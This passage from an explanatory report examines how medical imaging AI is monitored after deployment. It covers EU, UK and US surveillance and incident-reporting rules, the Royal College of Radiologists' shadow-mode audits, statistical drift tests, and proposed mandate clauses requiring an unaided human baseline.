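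Manufacturers must also use these data to keep reassessing whether a device's benefits outweigh its risks. This comes closer to requiring a human baseline, because the benefit of an AI system depends on how well doctors would do without it. But surveillance data come mainly from patients whose doctors used the device. If every patient gets the AI, the manufacturer has no current figure for how doctors perform without it and has to rely on old trials.

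Britain's strengthened surveillance rules apply to devices that go on the market or into use from 16 June 2025. According to the government guidance *Introduction and scope*, they include duties to notify the authorities of incidents and of preventive or corrective action. The rules have the same limitation if the manufacturer's data contain only cases handled with AI.

Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a manufacturer's planned updates in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The FDA finalised guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

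These plans are a good way to stop a bad update if the tests are demanding. But a new version can pass by matching the old one or reaching a fixed target, even if unaided radiologists with newer machines would now do better. The plans also cover only the manufacturer's changes, so a hospital replacing its scanners wouldn't trigger them.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that FDA guidelines on medical software emphasise continued, statistically valid monitoring of performance in actual use. It also cites a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA. Some of the other 91% may have plans that the reviewers could not see, but the figure suggests that outsiders usually cannot find out what monitoring a manufacturer intends to do.

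### Someone has to notice an incident

Surveillance rules also require manufacturers to report serious incidents. Under the AI Act, a provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or the deploying organisation becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days if somebody has died, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*.

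The Commission published draft guidance on reports of serious AI incidents in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). A hospital that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, which the draft interprets as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). To avoid duplicate reports, the AI Act limits its reporting duty for medical devices to infringements of fundamental rights. A missed cancer would normally fall under the device rules instead.

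All these deadlines start only after somebody notices a problem. Suppose the software and the remaining radiologist both clear a woman's mammogram, and her cancer appears 18 months later. For a deadline to start, someone must retrieve the old image, decide that the tumour was visible and suspect the software. People usually have little reason to do so, because most interval cancers (those that appear between screenings) do not result from reading mistakes.

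A fault affecting many women can go unreported for the same reason. If the software caused a few extra interval cancers in a year, each would look like any other, and the total could still be within chance variation.

Reporting also depends on people wanting to report. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports experts' views on monitoring, gathered by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Participants complained that there was a lack of incentives to report incidents and that incident monitoring depends too much on news coverage.

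Incident reports are useful for visible failures, such as a crash or an obviously wrong result, but they are a poor way to discover that an AI system has become worse than people. That comparison depends on average performance, and a single missed cancer does not show whether an unaided radiologist would have found it.

### The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance

Hospitals have the images, the reports and the patients' records, so they can monitor some things that manufacturers cannot. The most detailed advice for hospitals is *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, which the Royal College of Radiologists published in March 2026.

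The manufacturer remains legally responsible for post-market surveillance, while the radiology department is responsible for monitoring the software locally. The college recommends that each department put one person in charge of this monitoring and have them report regularly to the clinical director. It also recommends that departments report incidents to the British regulator themselves, without relying on the vendor. Its definition of an incident is usefully broad and includes events that almost caused an injury or that affected a patient's diagnosis.

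Since October 2024, British radiation rules have required hospitals to keep an inventory of software that helps to interpret X-rays and similar images. The inventory must list each program's current version and the year the hospital installed it. A precise record of updates makes it much easier to find out why results have changed. The college says the new device surveillance rules also started in October 2024, but the government gives the date as June 2025.

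In one of the college's examples, a department compared how software that measures lung nodules (small growths) analysed the same scans before and after an update. The two versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change the follow-up. The comparison does not show which version was right.

#### Shadow mode

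The college's example of a full audit covers software that looks for pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The audit begins in shadow mode, in which the AI analyses real patients' X-rays but clinicians can't see its results. Auditors then compare the AI's findings with the radiologists' reports, and an expert examines the disagreements.

From this comparison the department can calculate the enhanced detection rate:

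enhanced detection rate = cases found by the AI but missed in the report ÷ all confirmed cases.

Suppose radiologists reported 180 of 200 confirmed cases and the AI found the other 20. The enhanced detection rate is then 10%. It would still be 10% if the AI missed 30 of the 180 cases that radiologists reported, finding only 170 in total, fewer than the radiologists found alone. The rate measures how much the AI could add to human readings if radiologists accepted all its correct findings and it never misled them, but it does not show whether the AI could replace a reader.

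Shadow mode is valuable because the radiologists' reports are an independent human baseline for current patients and equipment. The department can use the same data to count what the radiologists and the AI each missed. Once the AI goes live, radiologists see its results, so their reports are no longer independent.

#### A weakness in the live audit

The college recommends repeating the audit after the AI goes live. In the more thorough version, software searches the reports for mentions of pneumothorax and compares them with the AI's findings:

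| | Report mentions pneumothorax | Report does not |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags it | True positive | False positive |
| AI does not flag it | False negative | True negative |

By these definitions, the AI counts as missing a pneumothorax only if the human report contains one. If the radiologist missed it too, the case counts as a true negative. Expert review does not correct this, because the expert looks only at cases where the AI and the radiologist disagree.

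This overstates the AI's performance even in shadow mode, and the problem gets worse when radiologists can see its results. If they trust the AI and look less carefully at X-rays it has not flagged, its measured sensitivity can rise while its true sensitivity falls, as in the earlier example of 1,000 cancers.

The definitions can also understate the AI's accuracy. If it correctly flags a pneumothorax that the radiologist overlooked, the case is initially counted as a false positive. Expert review can correct this error because the AI and the report disagree. To find cases that both missed, a department could also re-read a random sample of X-rays that both cleared.

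The college also describes a simpler audit, in which staff review only the X-rays that the AI flagged. This shows how many of the flags are correct, but doesn't show what the AI missed.

#### When disagreement rises from 3% to 8%

The college suggests, for example, that a department might review its cases if the rate of disagreement between the AI and radiologists rose from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits. This is a sensible reason to investigate, but with 100 cases per audit, the rise would be from three disagreements to eight, which could easily be chance. Each audit would need about 320 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise, according to the formula for sizing a holdout. The college leaves sample sizes and thresholds to each department.

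A fall from 8% to 3% may deserve just as much attention, since radiologists may have stopped checking the AI. The college says that a department looking only for changes over time may not need an expert to establish the truth, provided it uses the same method throughout. An unchanged method can detect a change, but it cannot show whether the change is good or bad, because the radiologists whose reports it relies on may have changed too.

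The college's general advice is better than its example of a pneumothorax audit. The college says the reference standard should ideally be pathology results or the patient's final outcome, with radiologists' reports and follow-up scans as alternatives. A breast screening programme can follow this advice by using biopsies and cancer registries. This is harder for pneumothorax, since a small one may heal without anyone recording it, so it is understandable that the example uses reports.

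### Better methods would still need a human baseline

Better monitoring methods are one possible remedy for how little compliance reveals. Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They describe a field with few agreed standards. The problems they list include how to set performance baselines, how large a change should trigger action, how to detect drift and where to obtain reliable correct answers.

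They also report too little research on how people and AI systems influence each other. One participant asked how to document changes in users' behaviour after they work with a system. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the published papers, so Rao and colleagues think researchers may have neglected the subject.

The evidence consists largely of anonymous remarks and focuses on generative AI (systems that produce text or images), so it doesn't show how common these problems are in radiology. Still, it suggests that a regulator could not simply order companies to follow best practice, because many of these questions have no agreed best practice.

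Dolin and colleagues propose that hospitals using AI for predictions or diagnoses replace occasional manual checks with statistical tests whose error rates are known in advance. A hospital would first test whether its patients or data had changed. If they had, it would test whether the AI had become less accurate, and then look for the groups of patients most affected.

Let *M*₀ be the AI's accuracy before deployment, *M*₁ its accuracy now, and *τ* the largest fall that the hospital considers acceptable. The second test looks for evidence that

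*M*₀ − *M*₁ > *τ*.

This improves on an arbitrary trigger because the hospital must decide how large a fall matters and how many false alarms it will tolerate. The drift charts described earlier make a similar trade-off. The main practical difficulty is getting correct answers for recent cases. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that these answers are often late, expensive or unavailable.

The test compares the AI with its own past. To find out whether it has fallen behind people, a hospital would need to replace *M*₀ with *H*₁, the current accuracy of unaided people on the same cases:

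*H*₁ − *M*₁ > *τ*.

Suppose the AI's sensitivity was 85% at launch and is 83% now, and the hospital accepts a fall of up to three points. Even with perfect data, the first comparison raises no alarm, because the fall is only two points. If unaided radiologists' sensitivity would now be 88%, the second comparison shows that the AI is five points behind them. No statistical method can supply *H*₁ if nobody is reading cases unaided.

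### Clauses for a mandate

A legislature or health agency that makes AI compulsory could require the missing comparison in the same mandate. The clauses below are inferences from the evidence on surveillance and human baselines, except where a source proposes something similar.

The first would require a human baseline before the mandate starts. The Royal College of Radiologists already describes shadow mode as a first stage of an audit, and the mandate could make that stage a condition of compulsory use. The programme would store the images, the readers' unaided verdicts and the AI's results, and later add patients' outcomes. The sample must be large enough to detect the difference of interest. In the earlier example of blinded reading, detecting a difference of one cancer per 1,000 women required about 24,000 women.

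Unaided work also has to continue after the mandate starts. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods without AI in colonoscopy, and the Durham statisticians propose holdouts for risk scores. Where a person still reads every case, the mandate could instead require them to give a verdict before seeing the AI's result. The mandate should set a minimum amount of unaided work and require the programme to count it, so that managers cannot drop it unnoticed when they are short of staff. American aviation regulators, for example, encouraged manual flying but did not know how much of it pilots did. If the unaided work involves withholding the AI from patients, the mandate also needs the legal exemption discussed earlier.

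A further clause should guarantee access to outcome data. Rao and colleagues describe how trade secrets, privacy law and promises to customers can prevent organisations from sharing what a monitor needs. For breast screening, the evaluator would need cancer registry data on women the programme cleared as well as those it recalled, linked to the AI's scores, the software version and the X-ray machine. The programme should keep everything until the outcomes are complete.

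The evaluator should be independent of the vendor. Under the AI Act and device law, companies do much of the monitoring of their own products. One participant in the NIST workshops asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?" A health agency that chose the software may also be reluctant to find fault with it, so a separate body with its own budget and the right to publish would be better. EDITH's researchers, who aim to develop a way of monitoring AI after a national rollout, could help design the method.

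Finally, the mandate should have a review date late enough for outcomes to be known. If compulsory use in breast screening began in January 2028, two years of follow-up for everyone screened in the first year would end in December 2030. The programme would then need time to link the cancer records, so a full review would be unlikely before 2031. A major update or change of equipment should prompt an earlier check of recall rates and unaided readings, which take less time to collect.

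The mandate should also say what happens if the evidence is missing. If AI use stays compulsory by default, a programme faces no consequences for failing to collect a human baseline. If use becomes voluntary unless the evaluator can show that the AI is still at least as good as unaided people, both the programme and the vendor have a reason to make sure that someone keeps measuring unaided performance.
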